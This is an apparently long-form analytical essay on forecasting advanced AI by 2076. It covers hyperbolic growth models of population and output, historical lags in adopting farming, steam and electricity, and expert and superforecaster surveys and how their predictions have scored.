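Dividing both sides by y gives a growth rate of s × y^B. If B is 0, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. If B is greater than 0, the growth rate rises with size, which is called hyperbolic growth, and the solution is:

y = [s × B × (T − t)]^(−1/B)

As the time t approaches the finite date T, y goes to infinity. For example, if B is 1 and one doubling takes a hundred years, the next takes fifty, the one after that twenty-five, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into two hundred years.

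In 1960 three researchers in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois fitted a curve of this kind to 24 estimates of the world's population since the time of Christ. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, reasoned that animals mostly compete as their numbers grow, whereas people can talk to one another and cooperate, so a larger population might grow faster. Their best fit was:

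population = 179 billion / (years left until T)^0.99

The estimate for T was 2026.87, give or take five and a half years. The three researchers put it at Friday, 13 November 2026, Heinz von Foerster's birthday. The University of Illinois alumni association's *Ingenious* (2020) calls the formula "tongue-in-cheek", but the curve fitted very well, typically to within 7%. The researchers also calculated that Charlemagne could have used it to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

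Doomsday passed last month with about 8.3 billion people alive. The formula had held up for a while after 1960 before going badly wrong:

| Years before doomsday | Date | Population by the formula | Actual population, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | November 1926 | 1.9 billion | 2.0 billion |
| 50 | November 1976 | 3.7 billion | 4.2 billion |
| 25 | November 2001 | 7.4 billion | 6.3 billion |
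| 10 | November 2016 | 18 billion | 7.5 billion |
| 1 | November 2025 | 179 billion | 8.3 billion |

The reason it failed is easier to see with the explanation that Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gave for the older pattern:

1. One person's use of an idea doesn't stop anyone else from using it. The more people there are to have ideas, the faster technology improves.
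2. While people live near subsistence, their numbers rise until they have used up whatever extra food better technology provides. Population therefore grows in step with technology.

Together these make the growth rate of population proportional to its size, so B is 1. Kremer also found that among societies with no contact with one another, those that started with more people had faster technological change, as the explanation implies.

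In the twentieth century, people stopped having more children as their incomes rose. Women had an average of 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s. One common explanation is that as technology made education more valuable, parents chose to have fewer children and spend more on each. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought that keeping the population steady would require a deliberate control mechanism, which they called a "peoplo-stat", to reduce families to just over two children. Family size has since fallen close to that level, mostly without such a mechanism.

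Population growth began to slow within about a decade of their article. The pattern had lasted for two thousand years and showed no sign of this change, even though they extended it only 4% beyond their last data point.

### Roodman's explosion in 2047

Roodman applied the same kind of equation to world output instead of population. He added a term for steady decay and a random shock at every moment, so the model produces many possible histories, including some in which a plague delays growth by centuries. Using data going back to 10,000 BC, he estimated B at 0.55, which means that each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46%. Output becomes infinite by 2047 in half of the simulated futures, and eventually in practically all of them.

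Roodman knows that output can't become infinite. He suggests taking the result as a sign of instability, meaning that output might grow enormously or that growth might destroy something it depends on. When he included natural resources that production depletes in a related model, output shot upwards and then fell to zero.

The date is fairly robust to errors in the ancient data. Raising or lowering every figure by its margin of error kept it between 2043 and 2050. The choice of data matters more. Including the years before 10,000 BC and yearly figures since 1950 moved the date to 2060, while fitting population alone moved it to 2175. When Roodman used only output per person, the typical simulated history exploded before 6600 BC. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports a similar problem. Extrapolating the pattern of growth between the years 500 and 1000 leads to infinity around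 2100, but extrapolating the pattern between 1300 and 1950 leads to infinity in the late twentieth century.

Recent growth is a more serious problem for the model. Growth was faster during the Industrial Revolution than the earlier data would lead us to expect, and it has been slower since 1960. If the economy followed a smooth curve with Roodman's B that reached infinity in 2047, it would now be growing by nearly 9% a year, about three times the actual rate. A commenter on the blog post *Hyperbolic growth* points out that the world economy has doubled three times since 1965, while its growth rate fell from about 6% to 3.5%. With a B of 0.55, three doublings should have roughly tripled the growth rate.

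In an article for Open Philanthropy, Roodman replied that earlier slowdowns each ended in a burst of innovation. Another burst is possible, but the equation gives no reason to expect it within any particular period. The 1960 forecast failed because richer economies no longer produce more people to have ideas, and this has also weakened the mechanism behind the curve. For the old acceleration to resume, something else would have to replace those extra people as a source of ideas.

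### One acceleration or several?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel doubts that growth has accelerated continuously. He traces Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He accepts that growth rose a great deal in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but finds almost nothing to suggest that this continued an older trend.

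An error well within the 75% margin would remove the trend in DeLong's figures. In those figures, the population grew 2.5-fold between the years 1 and 1500. At that rate, it would have grown about 450-fold in the 10,000 years before year 1, but it grew only about 42-fold, so growth seems to have sped up. If the population in year 1 was 240 million instead of 170 million, the growth rate up to 1500 would imply a 45-fold increase over the earlier period. The actual increase would be 60-fold, so the acceleration would disappear.

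Garfinkel fitted the equation to population data up to 1700 and found that the plausible values of B ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes 0, which would mean plain exponential growth. He thinks a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well. Farming societies got nearly all their energy from plants and animals, had few educated people and did almost no organised research. Growth could have risen when these limits went away.

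The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments. He agreed that the figures for the year 1 were too poor to use, but said that discarding them gives no reason to favour separate jumps. A model with three exponential curves has more adjustable numbers than a single accelerating curve, so it ought to fit better, yet it fits the relatively good data since 1500 badly. Christiano also argued that a long list of differences between farming and industrial societies makes a sudden jump harder to explain, because one would have to explain why they all changed together.

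Garfinkel answered that they did change within a few centuries, whatever the reason, and that some of these changes plausibly caused others. In one account, growing trade raised wages in England, high wages and cheap coal made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and the machines then led to more research. He was not very confident in this or any other explanation.

Roodman conceded that growth may well have come in episodes. But he complained that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B is 1, when any value above 0 eventually leads to infinity. He also found Hanson's model hard to justify in theory. Taken literally, it implies that industry was already growing 2 million years ago but took a long time to become visible.

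The disagreement matters less for the future than it seems to. Garfinkel thinks that if growth has jumped twice, there is a more than 50% chance that it will jump at least once more. But his estimate has no time limit, so it can't by itself justify expecting advanced AI within fifty years.

### Present growth cannot last

A simpler case for expecting change doesn't depend on ancient data. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky supposes that the world economy keeps growing by 2% a year, which is slower than it grows now. It would double every 35 years, and in 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. Our galaxy probably has fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's.

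Economic value isn't the same as matter, and people might get ever more enjoyment out of the same atoms. Karnofsky allows for this but doubts it could go so far. He concludes that the growth of the past two centuries is a temporary phase, which will end when growth slows down, a catastrophe destroys the economy, or growth speeds up until it hits a limit.

Many readers answered that they would worry about this in a few thousand years. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky replies that he tries to look at history as an observer billions of years old would, to whom the present rate of growth has only just begun. Our time is certainly strange from that point of view, but 8,200 years contain 164 fifty-year periods. If the change, which could also be stagnation or collapse, were equally likely to come in any of them, the chance of it coming in the next one would be 0.6%.

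Karnofsky makes better use of the history when he replies to people who demand extraordinary evidence for advanced AI because it would break a pattern of steady growth. That pattern is only about two hundred years old, and earlier growth was very different. In *A note on historical economic growth*, he adds that this reply works whether growth accelerated continuously or in jumps, though he thinks it is somewhat weaker in the second case.

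### Where AI comes in

None of these models includes AI. Hanson and Roodman modeled the size of the economy, and von Foerster and his colleagues modeled population. If a curve implies that growth will speed up in 2047, the cause could be AI, cheap energy or something nobody has thought of.

Hanson and Roodman both suggest AI as a likely cause, but for reasons unrelated to the fit. Roodman thinks AI is the most plausible way for output to grow so much. Hanson noted that computer hardware had been doubling every year or two for decades, and that several people expected computers to replace most human labour. He mentioned nanotechnology, which means building things atom by atom, as another possible source of fast growth.

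*Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*, Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), argues that AI could restore a feedback loop that ended when families got smaller. Before then, more output supported a larger population, which produced more new ideas, which raised output further. Companies today can build more machines but not more workers. If machines could do the workers' jobs, more output would pay for more machines, which would produce more output. Machines could also do research, supplying the new ideas that used to come from a growing population.

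FAI's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that such models are extremely sensitive to one number. Suppose a 1% increase in machines and other capital raises output by α%. If α is slightly below 1, growth slows over time, but if it is slightly above 1, output rapidly approaches infinity. Nobody knows α for an economy that runs on AI. These models also describe what would follow if advanced AI existed, so they can't be evidence that it is coming.

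Hanson suggested looking for a new mode of growth while it is still small, since it should exist long before it affects the whole economy, as farming did for thousands of years before 4856 BC. AI companies' revenue has been growing several-fold a year, which is the sort of early sign he had in mind. In a similar calculation in 2020, Christiano found that an automated part of the economy that doubled every year or two would add about five percentage points to world growth by the time it made up a tenth of the total. But Hanson also warned that parts of the economy often grow much faster than the whole and almost always slow down once the economy's size limits them, as happened with railways and personal computers.

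A new growth mode and advanced AI could also arrive at very different times. Machines that do only half of all jobs might speed up growth even if no general system exists. Or a company might build a general system in 2040 that has little effect on world output until much later. Even a reliable date for one would therefore be a poor guide to the date of the other.

The precedents mainly affect how far people should lower a forecast of advanced AI because of how strange it would be. Suppose someone judges from the progress of AI that there is a 30% chance of advanced AI by 2076, then cuts this to 5% because they think the world never changes that much. The history of farming and industry is a good reason to undo most of that cut, but not to go above 30%.

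## How long adoption takes once a capability exists

If a company finished a general AI system in 2040, most offices would not change immediately. Before AI can change a society, someone has to build a system that can do people's jobs, many people and firms have to use it, and they have to reorganise their work around it. The argument from history tends to merge these three steps. Its conclusion is about building the system, but its precedents, farming and industry, are examples of societies reorganising their work.

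Whether slow adoption matters to a fifty-year forecast therefore depends on the target:

| Target | What has to be true by 2076 | Could slow adoption alone make the forecast fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI | A system could do the cognitive work of essentially all present jobs | No |
| HLMI | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | No |
| Full automation of labour | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | No, though some survey respondents may have assumed so |
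| AGI in OpenAI's charter | Systems outperform people at most economically valuable work | Probably not, but the wording is loose |
| Transformative AI | AI has changed the world as much as farming or industry did | Yes |

The last term, which Sarma and colleagues trace to a 2016 essay by Holden Karnofsky, is the only one that requires society to have changed. The other four leave the whole fifty years for research. To transform the world by 2076, a general system would have to exist by 2036 if society needed forty years to adopt it, or by 2056 if society needed twenty.

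### Farming, steam and electricity

Farming took about 3,500 years to cross Europe. It began to spread there from the Near East about 9,000 years ago and reached the north about 5,500 years ago, according to Fort (2015), in *Demic and cultural diffusion propagated the Neolithic transition*. To estimate its speed, Pinhasi, Fort and Ammerman (2005), in *Tracing the Origin and Spread of Agriculture in Europe*, compared the ages of 735 early farming sites with their distances from possible starting points in the Middle East. For some starting points, age and distance fitted a straight line well. Gangal, Sarson and Shukurov (2014), in *The Near-Eastern Roots of the Neolithic in South Asia*, report that farming spread at an average of about one kilometre a year in Europe, or 25 kilometres in a generation, and 0.65 kilometres a year towards the Indus Valley.

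Fort concludes that farming spread through the Balkans and central Europe partly because farmers had children who settled new land, while in northern Europe foragers mostly learned it from their neighbours. Neither process is much like installing software, so the speed at which farming spread is a poor guide to how quickly people will adopt AI.

Steam is a closer comparison. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712, and James Watt patented a much better one in 1769. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated how much steam engines and railways together added to the yearly growth of output per worker in Britain:

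| Period | Contribution of steam, in percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.21 |

Steam's main effect came about eighty years after Watt's engine and well over a century after Newcomen's. One reason for the delay is that even a fast-growing technology has little effect on the whole economy while it is a tiny part of it. Crafts estimated one part of steam's contribution by multiplying the growth of steam power per worker by the share of national income that went to the owners of steam engines. Steam power per worker grew at similar rates in the two periods, 4.3% a year from 1760 to 1800 and 5.2% from 1850 to 1870. But the income share rose from 0.1% to 1.2%, which made this part of the contribution more than ten times as large.

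The estimates leave out the benefits that other industries got from steam without paying for them. These benefits were probably larger after 1850, so including them would make the early period look even less important.

However, much of the eighty years was spent improving the steam engine and should not count as adoption lag. A Newcomen engine burned 30 pounds of coal to do work that took Watt's engine 12.5 pounds, a high-pressure engine of the mid-nineteenth century 5, and the best engines of the early twentieth century 2. Water power was cheaper for many mills until the engines improved, so keeping a water wheel in 1800 was often sensible. Steam only drew level with water in 1830. Watt's engine is more like GPT-3 than like a finished general system, so part of its lag corresponds to the years before advanced AI exists.

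Electricity is a better test of adoption, because engineers understood by about 1900 what electric motors could do for a factory. The economic historian Paul David traced its adoption in *The Dynamo & the Computer* (1990). Edison opened his first power stations in the early 1880s. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they didn't supply half until around 1920. The large gains in productivity came in the 1920s, about forty years after the first stations.

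Factory buildings caused most of the delay. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft, which drove every machine through belts. Owners stacked their factories on many floors around the engine, as the History News Network describes, and had to place the work where the shafts ran. At first, most owners who bought electric motors used them to turn the old shafts, which changed very little. The big savings came from putting a separate motor on every machine. Without overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with machines arranged in the order of the work, and a fault in one section no longer stopped the rest. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, found that these improvements mattered more than the energy saved, because factories got more output from the same workers and equipment.

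Owners needed new factories to get these benefits, and it made no sense to tear down old ones that still worked. Industries that were already expanding, such as tobacco and metal goods, electrified first. Few architects and engineers knew how to design the new plants, and the only way to learn was to build them. Electricity also stayed relatively expensive until about 1914 to 1917. In the 1920s, manufacturing productivity grew about five percentage points a year faster than in the previous decade. David linked roughly half of that acceleration statistically to the spread of electric motors. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attributed the surge to the new kind of factory.

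Computers also required firms to reorganise, though this meant changing office work more than buildings, as the IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) points out. David thought this might be even harder, because old factories eventually wear out and have to be rebuilt, whereas a firm's old records and procedures can last indefinitely.

### AI as normal technology

In April 2025 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they don't mean unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They mean that AI will change the economy over decades, because every advance has to pass through four stages and something slows it down at each. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank set the stages out roughly like this:

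| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Scores on tests | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Products | A program that helps people write code | Trials of whether it helps users | Reliability, and the last details of a real task |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning to use it, and safety |
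| Reorganisation | Software made for one person's needs | Economic statistics | Changes to firms, laws and norms |

The gap between the first two stages is easy to miss. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth on the bar exam, but lawyers' daily work is different from answering exam questions. Epic's tool for detecting sepsis looked accurate in the company's own tests, then missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor have since co-written a paper proposing that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026). Leading models answered the easy questions in Google's Humanity's First Exam inconsistently, which suggests that the proposal is sensible.

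At the third stage, headline figures can exaggerate how much people use a technology. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but this came to only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, according to the essay as quoted in *Lab vs. Life*, Second Thoughts' detailed review of it. At the fourth stage, the changes depend on many people agreeing. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone involved knows the drawbacks of the delay.

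Adoption also affects how quickly capabilities improve. Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI has already learned most of what it can from the internet and now has to learn from being used. The chess program AlphaZero surpassed every human player after a few hours of practice against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because each version had to perform well enough on real roads before engineers could collect the data to improve the next. If most jobs are more like driving than chess, slow adoption will hold back capabilities too.

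Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), answers people who took the essay as a prediction that AI would stall. They expect impacts to be slow "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against their view. They expect slow impacts even from AI that improves itself, because a better design can't remove external obstacles such as regulation. In a footnote, though, they say their whole thesis might be wrong, and is more likely to be if AI does improve itself.

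Most of this is compatible with advanced AI by 2076. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly forecast the second and third events, and "decades" could easily mean fewer than five. According to one forum post, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, Narayanan expects something very like AGI to develop gradually over the next few decades. Only the feedback from use to capability bears directly on the argument from history, and recent progress makes it look weaker than it did in April 2025. AI agents have improved at the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index much faster than self-driving cars improved, although the index leaves out jobs that depend most on knowing a particular workplace.

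### Does software spread faster?

Factories had to wait for new buildings, but a company can offer a new AI model to millions of people on the day it is ready. Anthropic (2025), which sells such models, reported that 40% of American employees used AI at work, up from 20% two years earlier, and that AI had reached in two years a level of adoption that took the internet about five. It says adoption was fast because people already have computers and internet connections and can use AI by typing or speaking.

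Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deploying a tool takes a day, but its diffusion may take years because people have to change their habits. They note that nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. The same example shows that a barrier to adoption can fall quickly. When GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, use of reasoning models rose dramatically without users having to learn anything.

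The historical record doesn't clearly show that every stage of adoption is getting shorter. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) counts fourteen years from Edison's breakthrough to the first usable product, which it takes to be the 1896 power line from Niagara Falls. It counts six years for computers and six for AI, from AlexNet to the language model GPT-2. By its count, the next stage, from first usable product to mass standard, has stayed at about four years. These figures depend heavily on what counts as a usable product, and few people in 2019 would have called GPT-2 one.

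Speed also varies between industries. AI coding assistants became widespread among software developers within one to four years of release, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Medical systems that match human accuracy in research often need another three to five years for approval, training and integration into hospitals. Even that is short compared with the forty years electricity took.

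AI could spread faster than electricity did because, unlike an electric motor, it could do part of the work of adoption. A general system could study how a firm works, rewrite its old software, move its records and train its staff, which could relieve the kind of expert shortage that slowed electrification. Second Thoughts adds that AI might adapt to existing jobs, whereas firms had to adapt to earlier machines, and that bold firms could drive cautious ones out of business.

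This reply is convincing when the obstacle to adoption is skilled work, but weak when adoption requires permission. An AI system that can design a better hospital still can't grant itself a medical licence or make patients trust it. Competition won't remove those limits if the law applies to every competitor, and Narayanan and Kapoor think society should keep many of them. Advanced AI therefore seems likely to spread through software and office work faster than electricity spread, but not necessarily through medicine or government.

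### What the figures for 2026 show

A quarter of American businesses now use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reported in December in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. AI use is more common among workers than among firms, as was the case with electricity and personal computers. In Gallup's third-quarter survey, 53% of employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect from AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37%.

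Programming is the best place to look for larger effects, since developers adopted AI early and the models are very good at coding. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in September in *AI boosts worker productivity*.

A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose that writing code was a share s of the work behind each release, and that AI made this part 2.8 times as fast and left the rest unchanged. The work per release would fall to

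(1 − s) + s/2.8

of its old level. Releases rise by 30% if this equals 1/1.3, which makes s about 36%. Even if AI then wrote all the code instantly, releases would rise by only 56%, because people would still have to do the other 64% of the work at the old speed. The 180% is the top of the study's range, and a smaller speed-up would imply a larger share for coding, so the exact numbers don't mean much.

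Narayanan and Kapoor predicted this pattern. They argue that earlier technologies have already sped up the easy parts of most work, so AI often improves a step that wasn't the bottleneck. But the other 64% is also largely cognitive work, such as testing and deciding what to build, which advanced AI could by definition do. The result is good evidence that AI that does part of a job has a limited effect, but much weaker evidence about AI that could do the whole job.

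Radiology seems to show the same thing. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. The Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, but has 55% more radiologists than when Hinton spoke, according to Prospect. Narayanan doubts that this is because radiologists are still better at some identifiable task, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. If so, even a system that passed every test of a radiologist's skills might not replace radiologists soon. There are early signs of displacement in other occupations. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* cites an estimate that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by 16% relative to others.

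Revenue figures support the other side. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. Revenue avoids the main weakness of surveys, because a customer who tries a chatbot twice a year adds almost nothing to it. The twelvefold increase means some customers are using AI far more intensively, even though most businesses don't use it at all.

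But that revenue is only about $68 billion a year, roughly 0.1% of the world's wages. It grew by 47% over the previous quarter. At that pace it would reach a tenth of all wages in about three years, but growth had already slowed from 144% the quarter before. Steam power also grew quickly for decades while it was too small to affect the British economy. AI would stay that small for much less time if its revenue kept growing at the present rate.

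## What experts forecast and how their forecasts have scored

Several groups have asked AI researchers and experienced forecasters when advanced AI will arrive. Most of the headline results give a 50% chance of something like advanced AI by a date between the 2040s and the 2070s, which is within the fifty-year window. But people have given very different answers to nearly the same question, and AI has already reached many nearer-term milestones earlier than they forecast.

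### The AI Impacts surveys

Experts in an early poll by Müller and Bostrom, first published in short form in 2014, were more confident than most later groups. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The poll's definition of HLMI was easier to meet than the one used in later surveys.

The research group AI Impacts has run the longest series of surveys. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) went out in October 2023 to everyone the group could find who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. The group reached 18,459 working email addresses, offered $50 and got 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. Each respondent to a timing question gave three pairs of dates and probabilities. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The table gives the year in which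 the averaged curve reached 50%.

| Survey | Respondents | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | Late 2130s |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for HLMI hardly changed over six years, then moved thirteen years earlier in the next year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the last two surveys, which probably explains the shift. But Grace and colleagues also asked about 32 specific tasks in both of those surveys, and those dates moved only one year earlier on average, so researchers had apparently become much more optimistic about HLMI as a whole than about the individual tasks.

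The 2023 forecasts are also inconsistent. Respondents expected AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by 2050, but the forecast for HLMI was 2047. HLMI means doing every task better than people, so it should not come before AI can do the hardest task on the list. Different people answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but the inconsistency is a reason not to read much into differences of a few years.

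People who accept a survey invitation may differ from those who ignore it. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, responds in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risks from AI and that 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it. People who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI eleven years earlier than others but were less likely to respond, so the clearest bias in the sample probably makes the dates slightly too late. Grace still thinks the forecasts are only rough estimates.

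### How wording moves the answers

AI Impacts asked half of its respondents when the chance of a milestone would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and asked the other half how likely the milestone was within 10, 20 and 40 years. For high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the first group put the 50% point 17 years away, and the second group put it 34 years away.

The effect is even larger in combination with the choice between HLMI and full automation of labour. These are the median answers from 2023, before any curve-fitting, as reported by Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*:

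| Target | People asked for dates | People asked for probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 50% in 20 years, 90% in 50 years | 30% in 20 years, 50% in 40 years |
| Full automation of labour | 50% in 70 years, 90% in 100 years | 2% in 20 years, 10% in 50 years |

When asked for a date, the typical respondent thought high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 90% likely within fifty years. When asked for a probability, the typical respondent thought full automation was only 10% likely in the same period. The two outcomes are nearly the same as defined, and AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the gap of 80 percentage points must come mostly from the wording and order of the questions. The survey could therefore be used to support or oppose the argument from history, depending on which question is cited.

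This behavior suggests that most respondents had no settled view of when AI will arrive. They probably worked out an answer on the spot and took the dates or probabilities in the question as a hint about which answers were sensible.

Adamczewski combined both targets and both kinds of question, taking the median respondent's probability at each date. This gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 (fifty years after the survey) and 80% by 2103. Averaging the dates instead would be useless, because a few respondents entered such large numbers that the mean wait for a 50% chance of full automation was 784,000 years.

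This looks like the fairest single summary of the 2023 survey, though Adamczewski had very little confidence that medians were better than means. It also leaves out how much researchers disagreed. For 2048, a quarter of them gave a chance below 1% and another quarter gave one above 60%. Both targets include physical work, so the same people should have thought advanced AI by 2073 more likely than either target.

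### Superforecasters in 2022

AI researchers know a lot about AI but may have no particular skill at forecasting. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, brought experts and skilled forecasters together in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants included 89 experts on AI and other possible threats to humanity, and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions in earlier tournaments. They worked in teams for four months and had incentives to be accurate and to explain their reasoning well.

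One question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by a given date that AGI existed. These are the median answers in Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a post written with the institute:

| Group | Number answering | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27 to 32 | 1% | 21% | 75% |
| All experts | 12 to 15 | 3% | 46% | 85% |
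| AI experts | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

A straight line between the superforecasters' last two answers gives about a 49% chance by 2076. The experts' figures are higher, but they come from only five people, too few to represent the field.

Superforecasters' answers, like those of AI researchers, evidently depend on how the question is worded. After the tournament, the institute asked 78 of the superforecasters for the chance of AGI by 2070, this time defining it as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. Their median was 13%, while the straight line gives 42% for the same year. Part of the difference may come from who answered and how hard they tried, because the follow-up survey had no incentives for accuracy and included many people who had not answered the first question.

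They also made their tournament forecasts at an awkward time. The tournament closed on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

### The LEAP panel in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts of when AGI will arrive, collected in its eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. To count as AGI, a system on the market must do at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional who outperforms nine in ten colleagues. It must also cost at most five times as much as the human labour.

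This target is closer to advanced AI than any of the earlier ones. It is stricter about quality and cost, but looser because it allows the system to fail at a tenth of the tasks.

The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. On the assumption that it does arrive by then, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying each of these by 80% gives a rough overall forecast:

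| By the end of | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Rough overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance by 2076 would be roughly 60% to 70%. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047, so they no longer expect AGI much later than the experts do.

Multiplying the medians gives only an approximation, because the experts may not rank in the same order on both questions. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 95%, 80% and 30%, and the chance that it comes by 2065, if it comes before 2100, at 40%, 75% and 95%. The medians are 80% and 75%, which multiply to 60%. But the experts' own overall chances of AGI by 2065 are 38%, 60% and 29%, with a median of 38%. Multiplying the medians works if the experts who are surest of AGI also expect it soonest, which seems more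 likely.

The panel was also forecasting its own future opinion, because panelists were asked how likely it was that more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The institute has had trouble with such questions before. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it reworded an earlier result after criticism from a forum user called titotal. The average expert had predicted that 23% of panelists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, which is different from giving that scenario a 23% chance. The AGI question asks for a probability, so it is easier to interpret, but if the panel were slow to agree, the date would be later than the arrival of AGI itself.

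Participants in the eighth wave also estimated how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. On average, experts gave AI a 35% chance of ranking with electricity as a technology of the century, a 24% chance of ranking with agriculture as a technology of the millennium, and an 11% chance of reaching the level above that, whose example is the rise of humans. Among people who had also answered nine months earlier, the experts' average rose by 0.2 of a level and the superforecasters' by 0.4.

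Experts gave a combined 35% chance that AI would matter at least as much as agriculture by 2040, but the chance of AGI by 2039 comes to only about 20%. This is surprising if a technology's effects usually arrive decades after the technology. One figure is an average and the other comes from medians, which could explain some of the gap. Some panelists may also think that AI could rival agriculture without being fully general, and others may have used the scale loosely to mean "very important".

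### Scoring the forecasts

None of these forecasts of AGI can be scored yet, except that those giving it a small chance of arriving by now are consistent with its absence so far. The same groups also made shorter-term forecasts, and many of those can now be scored. Todd reviewed the record in October 2026 and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated progress over the previous eighteen months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, while AI experts came closer but still expected slower progress than occurred.

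Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people, most of whom found the survey through an AI newsletter or social media. They expected unusually fast progress, and half expected HLMI by 2030. The table combines their forecasts with some from the tournament, LEAP and Todd's review.

| Forecast | Who made it, and when | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% and 8.6% chances of gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Superforecasters and experts, 2022 | AI reached it in July 2025 |
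| A problem like a Millennium Prize problem solved in about 2054 | Median AI researcher, December 2024 | September 2026 |
| FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of 2025 | Epoch AI's median respondent, around the start of 2025 | 41% |
| FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 | Todd, August 2025 | 94% by September 2026 |
| 88% on a test of fixing real software faults by the end of 2025 | Epoch AI's median respondent | 81% |
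| 62% on a test of computer security by the end of 2025 | Epoch AI's median respondent | 82% |
| $16 billion in yearly revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI by the end of 2025 | Epoch AI's median respondent | $30 billion |
| A time horizon of 3.4 hours at 80% success by the end of 2026 | Median LEAP expert, spring 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May |

The second row comes from AI Impacts' fourth survey, of over 1,000 researchers, published in September 2026. That month, OpenAI published its solution to Navier–Stokes, one of the Millennium Prize problems. Researchers in the 2023 survey had forecast such a solution for about 2050, so researchers do not seem to have expected it any sooner in December 2024, less than two years before it happened.

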